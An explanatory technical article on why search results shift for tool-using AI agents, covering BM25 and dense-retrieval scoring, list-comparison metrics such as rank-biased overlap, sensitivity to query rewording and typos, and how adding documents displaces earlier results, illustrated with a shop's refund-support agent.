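# Retrieval instability and unreliable behavior in tool-using AI agents

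## How AI agents search, and what makes search results unstable

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads what they return and acts on it. Search is one of the most common tools. A company's files, a shop's help articles or the web contain far more text than a model can read for every task, so the agent relies on retrieval, which selects the few items in a collection that best match a query. Those items partly determine what the agent tells a user or does on the user's behalf.

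Retrieval instability is a change in the items a search retrieves when the information need has not changed. It can happen when a customer words a question differently, someone adds documents to the collection, or the agent picks other search terms when it runs the task again. Often the change has no consequences. But an agent that can send payments or edit records may act on a different document from one day to the next, and nobody may notice.

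### From a task to an action

Suppose an online shop has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14. Someone wrote a new help article but forgot to delete the old one. A customer who bought a kettle 20 days ago asks the shop's AI support agent for a refund. The agent has two tools, one that searches the help articles and one that issues refunds.

The model turns the customer's message into a short query, such as "refund period unwanted item". The search component, or retriever, scores the articles against that query and sorts them. Only the k highest-ranked articles, called the top-k, go into the model's input, and here k is four. The current 14-day rule ranks fourth and the outdated 30-day rule ranks fifth. The model applies the 14-day rule, finds that the period has run out, and declines the refund. If the two articles had swapped ranks, the same model with the same instructions would probably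 have called the payment tool. Their scores may differ by only a fraction of a percent, but only the article ranked fourth reaches the model.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means adding retrieved text to a language model's input before it answers. In its basic form, the designer fixes the steps, usually one search and then one answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from such pipelines because an agent's model chooses during the run whether to search, what to search for and how often. *Agentic-R* (2026), a paper on training retrievers for agents, describes this loop. In each turn, the model reasons about what information is still missing, writes a query and receives a set of passages, which are added to its input for the next turn. The cycle repeats until the model judges the material sufficient and answers. The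 ordered record of searches, tool calls and outputs in one run is called its trajectory.

Commercial chatbots work in much the same way. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the models' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. When shortening a prompt this much, a model could word the same need in many different ways. The cutoff for results is also low, with each query returning an average of about 14 results in ChatGPT, 9 in Claude and Grok, and 5 in DeepSeek.

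### How a retriever ranks items

Before any query arrives, software splits long documents into passages and builds an index, the stored data structure that a search runs against. What happens next depends on the scoring method, of which there are two main types.

Lexical retrieval ranks items by the words they share with the query. Its standard formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s and, according to *Latent Terms* (2026), remains "surprisingly competitive" with neural methods. It adds up one contribution for each query word t that occurs in the item d:

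$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here f(t,d) is the number of times the word occurs in the item. The fraction rises with that count but levels off. With k₁ (a setting unrelated to the k in top-k) at 1.2 and an item of average length, one occurrence gives 1.0, two give about 1.4, and the fraction stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs. The ratio |d|/avgdl compares the item's length with the average, and b sets how much extra length lowers the fraction.

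The other factor, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. In its classical form it depends on the number of items in the collection, N, and the number that contain the word, n:

$$\text{idf}(t)=\ln\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

If the shop has 1,000 articles, of which 200 contain "refund" and 5 contain "unwanted", the weights are about 1.4 and 5.2. A match on "unwanted" therefore counts for nearly four times as much as one on "refund", and an agent that leaves the word out of its query, or writes "unneeded" instead, can get quite a different ranking. N and n are counted across the whole collection, so adding new articles changes the scores of old ones.

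Dense retrieval works without shared words. A neural network assigns a vector, called an embedding, to the query and to each item, and the retriever ranks items by how close their vectors lie to the query's. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and sums the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. "Money back" can therefore match "refund" if their vectors point in similar directions. But near-duplicates are hard to tell apart. Two versions of a refund rule that differ in one number will usually have very similar embeddings, so a slight shift in the query's vector may change which ranks higher. Many systems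 run both BM25 and dense retrieval and merge the rankings because, according to Tang and colleagues, the two fail in different cases.

Comparing a query with millions of vectors is slow, so large systems use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which searches only a promising part of the collection and may miss some of the closest vectors. One popular design links nearby vectors in a graph and searches by following the links. Another groups vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters closest to the query. These indexes can still return repeatable results. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) rebuilt and searched several of them five times with fixed random seeds and got identical rankings every time.

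Retrieval is often followed by reranking. The retriever fetches many candidates, perhaps a hundred, and a slower model called a reranker compares them more carefully with the query and reorders them before the cutoff applies. A reranker could move the 14-day rule from rank four to rank one, but it cannot recover an article that the retriever never fetched.

### Instability and inaccuracy are different faults

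Accuracy is how well a result list matches an answer key. For example, *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines top-k accuracy as the share of queries whose top k results contain the answer. Stability is how closely two result lists match each other, so measuring it requires no answer key. The refund agent's results can therefore be both accurate and stable, accurate but unstable, stable but inaccurate, or neither.

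Retrieval is stable and correct if every reasonable search puts the 14-day rule in the top four results. It is stable but wrong if the shop never uploaded the new article, because every search then returns the 30-day rule and the agent overpays each time. Repeating the run will not reveal this fault, and making search more stable will not fix it. Retrieval is unstable but harmless if an article on packaging replaces one on sale items while the 14-day rule stays in the top four. It is unstable and harmful if the 30-day rule replaces the 14-day rule in some searches, so that two customers with the same case are treated differently.

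An agent can also fail after retrieving the right text, which looks the same from outside as a search failure. For example, the model may have the 14-day rule in its input but miscount the days and pay anyway. To check for this, a tester can hold the retrieved text constant and see whether the answers still vary.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, a 2025 paper from Capital One and the University of Maryland, makes a similar distinction between consistent and correct answers. In its example, a bank's assistant gives one set of instructions to a customer who wants to "close" a savings account and another to a customer who wants to "shut down" the account. Both sets may be correct even though they differ. A system can also be consistent but wrong if it gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question. Consistency and correctness are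 harder to separate when a question has a single short answer, because a system that gets every wording right is necessarily consistent.

Not all papers define "stability" the same way. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean how little a retriever's quality falls when the query or the collection is perturbed. By that definition, a search that replaces one good document with an equally good one is still stable. But an agent may act differently on the two documents, so the broader definition, which counts any change in the retrieved items, suits agents better. Not every such change is harmful, since the results should change once the shop uploads its missing article.

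### Why it stays hidden

The customer with the kettle sees the reply but not the ranking of search results behind it. Citations reveal only part of the evidence, even to a reader who checks every link. In the chat logs that Amani and colleagues examined, answers cited between 1.8% (Grok) and 34.1% (DeepSeek) of the returned results. Across the logs and a controlled experiment, between 14% and 53% of the claims made by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rested on search results that the answer did not cite.

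Developers can inspect the rankings, but many track a score for final answers instead. Tang and colleagues point out that a bad decision about the query shows up only as a weaker answer, "with no trace of where it was lost". Developers also can't tell from such a score whether the model ignored evidence or the retriever never found it.

Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because newly wrong answers can be offset by newly right ones. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) measured this effect by putting 400 questions to a system that searched a web collection once per question and passed the top eight documents to a fixed model. They then enlarged the collection from one part to seven and asked the same questions again. Accuracy, counted as exact matches with the reference answers, fell by only 1.5 percentage points, but answers from before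 and after the change disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time.

Language models vary from call to call, so the expansion of the collection did not cause all of that disagreement. Ning and Li therefore asked every question twice before the expansion and twice after it, and found that answers disagreed 10.9% of the time even when the collection had not changed. Subtracting this repeat noise leaves 10.25 percentage points, which they call excess answer churn. For 40 of the 400 questions, the two answers before the expansion agreed, the two after it agreed, and the new answer differed from the old. In one case, the system twice named a ship *The Devastator* and then twice named a different ship, *The Executor*. In another, two replies of "unknown" became two correct names. The system searched only once per question, so the 10.25 points are not an estimate for agents that search many times, which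 may either correct a difference or build on it.

### Comparing two result lists

To measure instability, one needs a number for how far two lists differ. Suppose the refund agent runs on Monday and again on Tuesday, and its search tool returns these four articles:

| Rank | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How to send an item back | When a refund reaches your account |
| 2 | When a refund reaches your account | How to send an item back |
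| 3 | Refunds on sale items | Refunds on sale items |
| 4 | Refund rule, 14 days (current) | Refund rule, 30 days (outdated) |

Overlap is the share of one top-k list that also appears in the other. Three of Monday's four articles appear again on Tuesday, so the overlap is 3/4, or 0.75. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists, which here is 3/5, or 0.60. Neither measure depends on the order of the results.

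Kendall's tau measures only how well two lists agree on order. It is the number of pairs of items that kept their order minus the number that changed order, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for a complete reversal. Both lists must contain the same items, so in practice people compute tau on the items the lists share. The three shared articles form three pairs, one of which changed order, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

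Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes in membership and order at once and gives the top of the list more weight. As Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain, it starts from the agreement A at each depth d, the share of items that the two lists have in common down to that rank. RBO is then a weighted sum:

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

The parameter p, which lies between 0 and 1, can be thought of as the probability that a reader working down both lists continues from each rank to the next. For Monday and Tuesday, agreement is 0 at depth one, 1 at depths two and three, and 0.75 at depth four. With p at 0.9, the sum over these four depths is 0 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.055, or about 0.23. This is a lower bound because the formula also includes ranks beyond the fourth, where the results are unknown. The usual approach is to assume that agreement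 stays at its last value, 0.75. The unseen ranks have a total weight of 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so they add 0.656 × 0.75, or about 0.49, which brings RBO to 0.72.

Tuesday's list differs from Monday's in two ways, and it is instructive to pull them apart:

| What changed | Overlap | Jaccard | Kendall's tau | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Only the refund rule | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
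| Only the order of the top two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Replacing the refund rule is the dangerous change, yet tau is still perfect because it is calculated only from articles that appear in both lists. The same thing happened in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who added about 1,980 documents to an index of about 7,920 and repeated 100 queries. Tau on the shared results was exactly 1.000, but only about 80% of the original top 50 remained. New documents had pushed out old ones without reordering the rest, a pattern called displacement.

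Tied scores are a smaller problem when comparing rankings. Corsi and Urbano found that, on average, 72% of the rankings from systems in TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign for search, contained items with equal scores. Software that breaks ties by document number makes two lists look more alike than they are. None of the four measures accounts for which items matter, so an RBO of 0.82 could reflect a change that leads to a wrongly paid refund or one that only brings up a different article about packaging.

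### Where instability comes from

One of the three sources of instability is the wording of the query. "Can I get my money back?" and "What is your refund period?" express the same need but share few words and have different embeddings. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that when a model answered a question inconsistently across prompt wordings, the retrieved documents were also much more likely to differ between wordings.

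Instability can also come from the collection or the search service. The same query can return different results after someone adds articles, rebuilds the index or replaces the embedding model.

The remaining source of instability is the agent's own choices about whether to search, which terms to use, how many searches to make and when to stop. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), rewording a question without changing its meaning flipped one model's decision to search in up to 55% of cases. Later choices also depend on earlier results. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of 14.44 million search requests from agents, reports that on average 54% of the terms an agent newly added to a query already appeared in the evidence it had retrieved. A changed result early in a run can therefore change the next query, even if the collection and the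 customer's words stay the same.

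## How rewording a query changes the results

Two customers who want the same refund rarely type the same sentence, and an agent that repeats a task may write a different query the second time. Rewording a query changes which words match in BM25 and moves the query's vector in dense retrieval.

### How one word can reorder a BM25 ranking

When a searcher replaces a word, the old word no longer contributes to the BM25 score. In the refund shop, "refund" had a weight of about 1.4 and "unwanted" about 5.2. Suppose article A contains each word once, article B contains "refund" three times but not "unwanted", and both are of average length. For the query "refund unwanted", A scores 1.4 + 5.2 = 6.6. B scores 1.4 × 1.57 = 2.2, because three occurrences of a word count 1.57 times as much as one.

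Now the agent writes "refund unneeded", and no article contains "unneeded". A's score falls to 1.4 while B's stays at 2.2, so B now ranks above A. If a few articles do contain "unneeded", the word adds a lot to their scores because it is rare, and they may rank above both A and B.

BM25 sums a score for each query word regardless of order, so shuffling the words does not change the ranking. Removing stopwords, which are very common words such as "is" and "the", changes little because BM25 gives them little weight. A typo usually has the same effect as deleting the word, since few documents contain the same typo.

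### How far a query vector has to move

In dense retrieval, every rewording moves the query vector at least slightly, and a little geometry shows when the move can matter. Let **q**, **a** and **b** be the embeddings of a query and two documents, all with length 1, so that cosine similarity is just the dot product. Document a leads document b by a margin m:

$$m=\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{b}=\mathbf{q}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})$$

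Rewording the query shifts its vector by **d**, to **q** + **d**. The new margin is

$$(\mathbf{q}+\mathbf{d})\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})=m+\mathbf{d}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})$$

For b to catch up, the last term must be negative and at least as large as m. A dot product can never be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the order can flip only if

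$$\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert\ \ge\ \frac{m}{\lVert\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

Two unit vectors with cosine c lie √(2 − 2c) apart. If the old and new queries have a cosine of 0.95, the distance between them is √0.1, or about 0.316. If two documents have a cosine of 0.8, they lie √0.4, or about 0.632, apart. The product of these distances is 0.2, so a rewording that looks minor could overturn a lead of up to about 0.2. This is much larger than the fraction of a percent that may separate the articles ranked fourth and fifth.

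This is a worst case, because the shift would have to point almost exactly from a towards b. Typical shifts change the margin much less. The retriever BGE-M3 uses 1,024-dimensional embeddings, and in a space of that size a shift in a random direction has only about 1/32 of its length along any given line, so it would change the margin by about 0.006 instead of 0.2. Real rewordings are not random, though. If the searcher replaces the word that distinguishes the two documents, much more of the shift will affect the margin.

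The condition also explains why near-duplicates swap places so easily. Suppose the shop's 14-day and 30-day refund rules have a cosine of 0.99, which puts them 0.141 apart. The same shift can overturn only leads of up to about 0.045, but a query that mentions no number of days gives neither rule much of a lead, so a small shift may be enough. The swap changes which rules the agent receives only if it happens across the top-k cutoff.

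The derivation assumes that the retriever scores documents by dot product. The retriever Hypencoder instead generates a small neural network from each query and scores documents with it. In *Hypencoder Revisited* (2026), this scoring method did not systematically reduce robustness across the five types of rewording tested, although misspellings hurt it more than they hurt dot-product models on datasets from the TREC evaluations.

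### When a new wording is a new question

People word the same information need in many ways. *Boosting Search Performance Using Query Variations* (2018) describes UQV100, a collection of 10,835 queries on 100 topics. Crowd workers read a short backstory and wrote the query they would use. In one backstory, someone hears of a cheap computer called the Raspberry Pi and wonders what it costs. After spelling correction, the average topic had 57.7 different queries.

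Not all of those queries ask the same thing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) compared 550 pairs of UQV100 queries by hand, each pair written for the same backstory. Only 57% of the differences they found left the meaning intact, such as "cures for a bald spot" against "cures for baldness". The other 43% made the question broader or narrower, or asked about a different aspect, such as the signs of a spider bite instead of the types of spider that bite gardeners. These percentages are approximate because the annotators agreed only moderately. A good retriever should return different results for different questions, so an experiment that blames the retriever for every change in results will overstate its instability.

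Typos are a special case. They damage the text, but a human reader can usually still tell what the searcher meant.

Most experiments on rewording measure the quality of the results with nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top ten. Each result at rank i earns its relevance grade g, discounted for its position, and the total is divided by the best total that any ordering could reach:

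$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Z is that best possible total. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second, 0.43 when it ranks fourth, and 0 when it ranks below the top ten.

Penha and colleagues automatically generated rewordings of 243 test queries, kept the 2,040 that passed a check for unchanged meaning, and ran them through seven ranking systems. On average, nDCG@10 fell by about 20%. On one of their two datasets, typos lowered it by 0.25 points, paraphrases by 0.08, conversion to keywords by 0.05, and swapping two words by less than 0.01.

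The effect on a single query can be much larger than those averages. Changing "right pelvic pain causes" to "causes pelvic pain right" cut the score of a reranker built on BERT, a 2018 language model, by 46%. Shortening "who is robert gray" to "robert gray" raised the score by 0.34 points. Always choosing the best wording would have gained 0.08 points over the original queries on one dataset and 0.06 on the other. The original wording is therefore only a reference point, and other wordings often score higher.

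Five of the seven systems used BM25 to fetch 100 candidates and a neural reranker to reorder them. When BM25 received the original query and only the reranker received the new wording, the average drop was 9% instead of 20%, so both stages are sensitive to wording.

### Retrievers built on large language models

Newer dense retrievers adapt language models with billions of parameters, so one might expect them to handle paraphrases better. Li and colleagues tested eight dense retrievers in April 2026. Two are smaller BERT-style models (Contriever and BGE-M3), three are general-purpose retrievers built on large language models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE), and three specialize in queries that require reasoning (ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed).

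The queries came from four datasets. MS MARCO contains web searches averaging 6 words. Natural Questions (NQ) has questions of about 9 words with answers in Wikipedia, FiQA has financial questions of about 11 words, and HotpotQA has questions of about 18 words that require combining several facts. Li and colleagues compared each query with every document vector so that an approximate index could not add errors. They repeated everything with five random seeds and reported the drop rate, the fall in nDCG@10 as a percentage of the original score.

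| Change | Example from NQ | Drop in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling one word | "ontario pc party" → "ontario pc paryt" | MS MARCO: 6–12% for Qwen3, Linq and GTE, about 17% for BGE-M3, 27% for DIVER and ReasonEmbed, 42% for Contriever |
| Replacing a word with a synonym | "iphone se come out" → "iphone se arriving out" | MS MARCO: 22–27% |
| Paraphrasing | "why does king from tekken …" → "Why the King of Tekken …" | MS MARCO: 13–20%; HotpotQA: about 3% |
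| Swapping two words | "plays the doc in back to the future" → "back the doc in plays to the future" | NQ: about 3% for Contriever, more for several larger models |
| Removing stopwords | "where does the donkey talk in the bible" → "donkey talk bible" | MS MARCO: 3–10%; NQ: about 20% for BGE-M3 |

The general-purpose retrievers handled typos far better than Contriever, but no family of models handled synonyms well. GTE was the most stable overall. Training for reasoning did not improve stability, and the reasoning-trained models DIVER and ReasonEmbed were more sensitive to typos than the general-purpose models. The retrievers differed less clearly on FiQA, where synonyms and paraphrases tended to do more harm than typos.

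Query length probably explains some of the differences between datasets. Changing one word alters a sixth of a typical MS MARCO query but only about an eighteenth of a HotpotQA query. This matters for agents because they tend to write short queries, as in the chat logs that Amani and colleagues studied.

The synonym figures need some caution. Li and colleagues generated synonyms with two methods from the earlier study. When Penha and colleagues checked the output of those methods by hand, they accepted only about 36% of the swaps from WordNet, a lexical database, and 62% of those from word embeddings. They rejected one swap that turned "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy". Li and colleagues describe no such check, and their own example contains the unidiomatic phrase "arriving out". Some of the 22–27% drop must therefore come from queries whose meaning changed. Other generated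 queries fail the check because they are identical to the original, and these can make the average drop smaller. The paraphrase figures need the same caution, since only about half of the paraphrases passed the earlier check.

A drop in nDCG@10 is also an imperfect measure of instability because it does not capture swaps between equally relevant documents. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* compared the result lists themselves and found that paraphrases often retrieved different documents.

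### Long queries and different styles

Changing a few words can worsen retrieval even when the query is long. Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, reworded queries from BRIGHT, a benchmark of difficult questions that average roughly 90 to 820 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the task. Replacing one to three words with synonyms from WordNet cut ReasonIR's nDCG@10 from 24.1 to 18.7 on a scale of 100, a drop of 22%. Inserting one or two unrelated words cut it to 19.8. Abdallah and colleagues suspect that training on carefully structured queries made ReasonIR sensitive to unexpected words.

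The score of GTE-Qwen2, which Li and colleagues call GTE, instead rose from 23.3 to 24.5 on BRIGHT after the synonym swaps. Both studies thus found it unusually steady, although even GTE lost more than a fifth of its score to synonyms on the short queries of MS MARCO. The rise on BRIGHT means that the changes in its results helped slightly more than they hurt, not that the results stayed the same. Across the four retrievers in this test, full paraphrases did less damage than swapped or inserted words.

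Style matters as well as vocabulary. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) compared searches of medical papers with queries in three styles:

| Style of query | Dense retrieval | SPLADE | Merged ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.780 | 0.720 | 0.828 |
| Conversational | 0.690 (−11.6%) | 0.704 (−2.3%) | 0.763 (−7.9%) |
| Semi-technical | 0.703 (−9.9%) | 0.618 (−14.2%) | 0.715 (−13.6%) |
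| Keywords | 0.804 (+3.0%) | 0.732 (+1.6%) | 0.808 (−2.4%) |

Like BM25, SPLADE matches words, but it uses a neural network that sets their weights and can add related words. It handled conversational queries best and semi-technical ones worst. The merged ranking had the highest nDCG@10 in every row but was not always the most stable, so picking the most accurate search method does not guarantee the greatest stability.

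Keywords raised the dense retriever's score here, but Penha and colleagues found that rerankers built on language models did slightly better with natural questions. No single query style suits every retriever. An agent that passes on the customer's sentence in one run and writes keywords in the next may get different results for that reason alone.

### Crowded embeddings as a warning sign

Li and colleagues looked for a way to spot fragile retrievers from the geometry of their embeddings, without rewording thousands of queries. For each retriever and dataset, they calculated the average cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of document embeddings. A high average means that the embeddings tend to point in similar directions.

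Retrievers with more crowded embeddings, measured by average cosine similarity, tended to lose more performance when queries contained misspellings or synonyms. Across seven retrievers, the correlation between crowding and the drop from misspellings was 0.92 on NQ and 0.91 on MS MARCO. For synonyms it was 0.85 and 0.97. The correlations were weaker on HotpotQA, at 0.75 for misspellings and 0.71 for synonyms. Crowding did not predict the drop from paraphrases on NQ or MS MARCO, so at best it is a warning sign for changes to individual words. The sample is also small, and the retrievers differ in size and training as well as in geometry. Another measure, of how evenly the embeddings use their dimensions, had no consistent link with the drops from rewording.

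Crowding does not seem to cause the fragility. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Qwen3 with a penalty for similar document embeddings. On FiQA, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.139 and nDCG@10 stayed at 35.5 out of 100, but the model did not become consistently more robust. The swap condition suggests a possible reason. If all embeddings share a large component, it cancels out when one document's vector is subtracted from another's, so removing it makes the vectors look more spread out but barely changes the margins that decide the ranking.

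Using a larger model helped somewhat more, at least within one family. On NQ, misspellings caused a 17.4% drop with the smallest Qwen3 retriever (0.6 billion parameters) and a 10.1% drop with the largest (8 billion). The gains for paraphrases and swapped words were smaller and less consistent. Li and colleagues also tried to reproduce GTE's stability by letting each word in the small Qwen3 model draw on the words after it as well as those before it, as GTE does, but this brought no consistent improvement either. GTE also resisted planted documents best, but no public account of its training is detailed enough to explain these results.

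### Training retrievers to ignore typos

Typos are the easiest rewordings to train against, because a program can produce as many as needed without changing what the searcher wants. They cause problems because language models such as BERT split words into pieces, so "robustness" becomes "robust" and "ness". The typo "robustnessd" does little harm because it keeps both pieces and only adds a "d", but a typo in the middle of a rare name can leave no familiar pieces.

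In *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) found that typos in queries cut a BERT-based retriever's MRR@10 on MS MARCO from 0.281 to 0.151. MRR@10 is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, or 0 if none appears in the top ten, averaged over all queries.

They combined two remedies. The first was data augmentation, in which a coin toss decides whether the model trains on the correct question or on a misspelled copy. The second was contrastive learning, which trains the model to place a question q close to its misspelled copy q⁺ and far from other questions q⁻. It does so by minimizing this loss:

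$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,\,q^{+})}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,\,q^{+})}+\sum_{j}e^{\text{sim}(q,\,q_j^{-})}}$$

In terms of the swap condition, the numerator shortens **d**, the shift that a typo causes. The sum in the denominator keeps the model from giving all questions the same embedding. The two remedies together raised the score on misspelled queries to 0.228 without lowering the score on correctly spelled ones. Typos in the most distinctive words, usually names, remained much harder, and the score on those queries rose only from 0.105 to 0.176.

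Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, trained a model to score passages nearly the same for a misspelled query as for the correct one. They also trained it to score queries against a given passage nearly the same whether or not the queries were misspelled. MRR@10 on misspelled MS MARCO queries rose from 0.143 to 0.260, against 0.336 on correct ones, which recovers about 60% of the loss. On 60 real misspelled queries, a small test, nDCG@10 rose from 0.276 to 0.432, against 0.673 for the corrected versions, which recovers less than 40%. Training on 40 misspelled copies of each query instead of one raised MRR@10 only from 0.251 to 0.260, and 60 copies brought no further gain.

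In *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024), Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas trained a retriever on all misspelled copies of a question at once and reached 0.261 on MS MARCO, practically the same score. Replacing BERT with CharacterBERT, which builds each word from its characters, helped more. With that change, Tasawong and colleagues' method scored 0.288 on MS MARCO and 0.529 on the real typos.

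Larger models may have reduced the problem further. The general-purpose retrievers that Li and colleagues tested lost 6–12% of their nDCG@10 to similar typos on MS MARCO, while the BERT version of Tasawong's method still lost about 23% of its MRR@10. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ. Typos also matter less when a language model writes the query, although it may copy a customer's misspelled product name.

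Synonyms and paraphrases matter more for agents and are harder to train against. Li and colleagues recommend training that moves a paraphrase's embedding closer to the original query's, but they did not test it. One obstacle is getting good training data. Penha and colleagues accepted more than 90% of the automatically generated typos they checked, but only about half of the paraphrases. A retriever trained on unchecked paraphrases may learn to ignore differences that matter. In the refund shop, for example, "cancel an order" and "return an order" look like paraphrases but fall under different rules, so a retriever that treats them as the same will consistently give some customers the wrong article.

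## How changes to the collection, the index or the search service change the results

Search results could change even if every customer used the same words. The shop may add or delete articles, split them into passages differently, or switch to another embedding model. An agent that searches the web also depends on a service that other people run and can change without notice.

### Why new documents push old ones out

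In dense retrieval, a document's score depends only on its own vector and the query's, so adding other documents doesn't change it. When the shop adds new articles, they may rank above, between or below the old ones, but the old ones stay in the same order relative to each other. New articles that enter the top-k therefore push out the lowest-ranked old ones first.

Because the scores are fixed, the Kendall's tau that Wang and colleagues measured after adding documents to their index had to be perfect, though they call the result striking. It held for all three approximate indexes they tested because an approximate index may miss a document but still sorts those it finds by the same scores.

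### How much of the old list survives

A short calculation predicts the size of the effect. Suppose a collection holds N documents and someone adds M more of the same kind, so that a new document is as likely as an old one to take any given rank. Each place in the new top-k then holds an old document with probability N/(N + M). Every old document in the new top-k was also in the old one, because new arrivals can only push an old document down. The expected overlap is therefore

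$$E[\text{overlap}]=\frac{1}{k}\cdot k\,\frac{N}{N+M}=\frac{N}{N+M}$$

The length of the list cancels out, so the formula gives the same share for a top 4 as for a top 50.

Measurements by Wang and colleagues and by Ning and Li can be used to check this prediction, though neither paper makes it. Ning and Li enlarged their collection from one shard (one part of a divided index) to seven. If the shards are equal in size and similar in content, one seventh of the old results should remain, or 1.14 documents out of eight.

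| Test | Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,920 documents plus 1,980 | Share of the top 50 retained | 0.80 | 0.79 to 0.81, depending on the index |
| 7,920 documents plus 1,980 | Lowest and highest share among 100 queries | about 0.66 and 0.94 | 0.64 and 0.92 |
| One shard to seven | Old documents left in the top eight | 1.14 | 1.19 and 1.09 |
| One shard to seven | Questions with no old document left | 29% | 28% and 30% |

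The paired figures in the last two rows come from Ning and Li's main set of 400 questions and a second set of 200 trivia questions. The prediction for questions with no old document left is (6/7)⁸. Ning and Li added the shards in a fixed order, not at random, so the close match may partly reflect how evenly that index was divided. Most answers kept their meaning despite the turnover in documents.

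Chance alone can produce nearly all of the wide range between queries (second row of the table). If each of 50 places has an 80% chance of holding an old document, the share of old documents retained has a standard deviation of about 0.057, and the extremes among 100 queries will usually lie about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. The range is therefore weak evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that some queries are much more sensitive to new documents than others.

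An article's chance of staying in the results also depends heavily on its rank, which the average overlap does not show. Suppose the shop adds 250 articles of the usual kind to its 1,000. The expected overlap is again 0.80, but the 14-day rule, which ranked fourth out of four, stays in the list only if all four places still hold old articles. The chance of that is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The article that ranked first has a more than 99% chance of staying in the top four.

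The size of an update is a poor guide to its effect on a query, because real additions rarely resemble the whole collection. N and M should therefore count only the documents that compete for the query. If 40 of the shop's 1,000 articles deal with refunds and it adds 20 more on refunds, the collection grows by only 2%, but a refund query keeps only 40/60, or two thirds, of its results. Adding 250 articles about kitchen appliances might leave the same query's results unchanged.

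### How new documents can reorder a BM25 ranking

BM25 scores depend on word rarity and average document length across the whole collection, so adding documents can reverse the order in which existing ones rank.

Suppose an agent searches for "refund unwanted", and two old articles of average length each match one of the words. An article about gifts contains "unwanted" once, and an article about payment times contains "refund" three times. With the word weights from the 1,000-article shop, the gift article scores 5.2 and the payment article scores 1.57 × 1.4, or 2.2.

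The shop then adds 100 average-length articles about blocking unwanted emails. Now 105 of the 1,100 articles contain "unwanted", so its weight falls to ln(995.5/105.5), or 2.24. The weight of "refund" rises slightly, to 1.50, because a smaller share of the articles contains it. The gift article now scores 2.24 and the payment article 2.36, so the two have swapped places although nobody edited either. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) uses a variant of the word weight that adds 1 inside the logarithm, and the two articles swap under that formula too.

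A change in average article length can have a similar effect. If many short articles bring the average down from 300 words to 200, a single match in a 300-word article counts 17% less than before, while one in a 100-word article counts 9% less (with k₁ at 1.2 and b at 0.75). If the longer article was only slightly ahead, the shorter one may now rank above it.

Such swaps happen only when the added documents differ from the old collection, as the emails do. If the new articles are about as long as the old ones and use each word about as often, BM25's weights barely change and the new articles mostly just displace old results, as they do in dense retrieval. For a one-word query, a change in the word's rarity multiplies every score by the same factor, so only a change in average document length can reorder the results.

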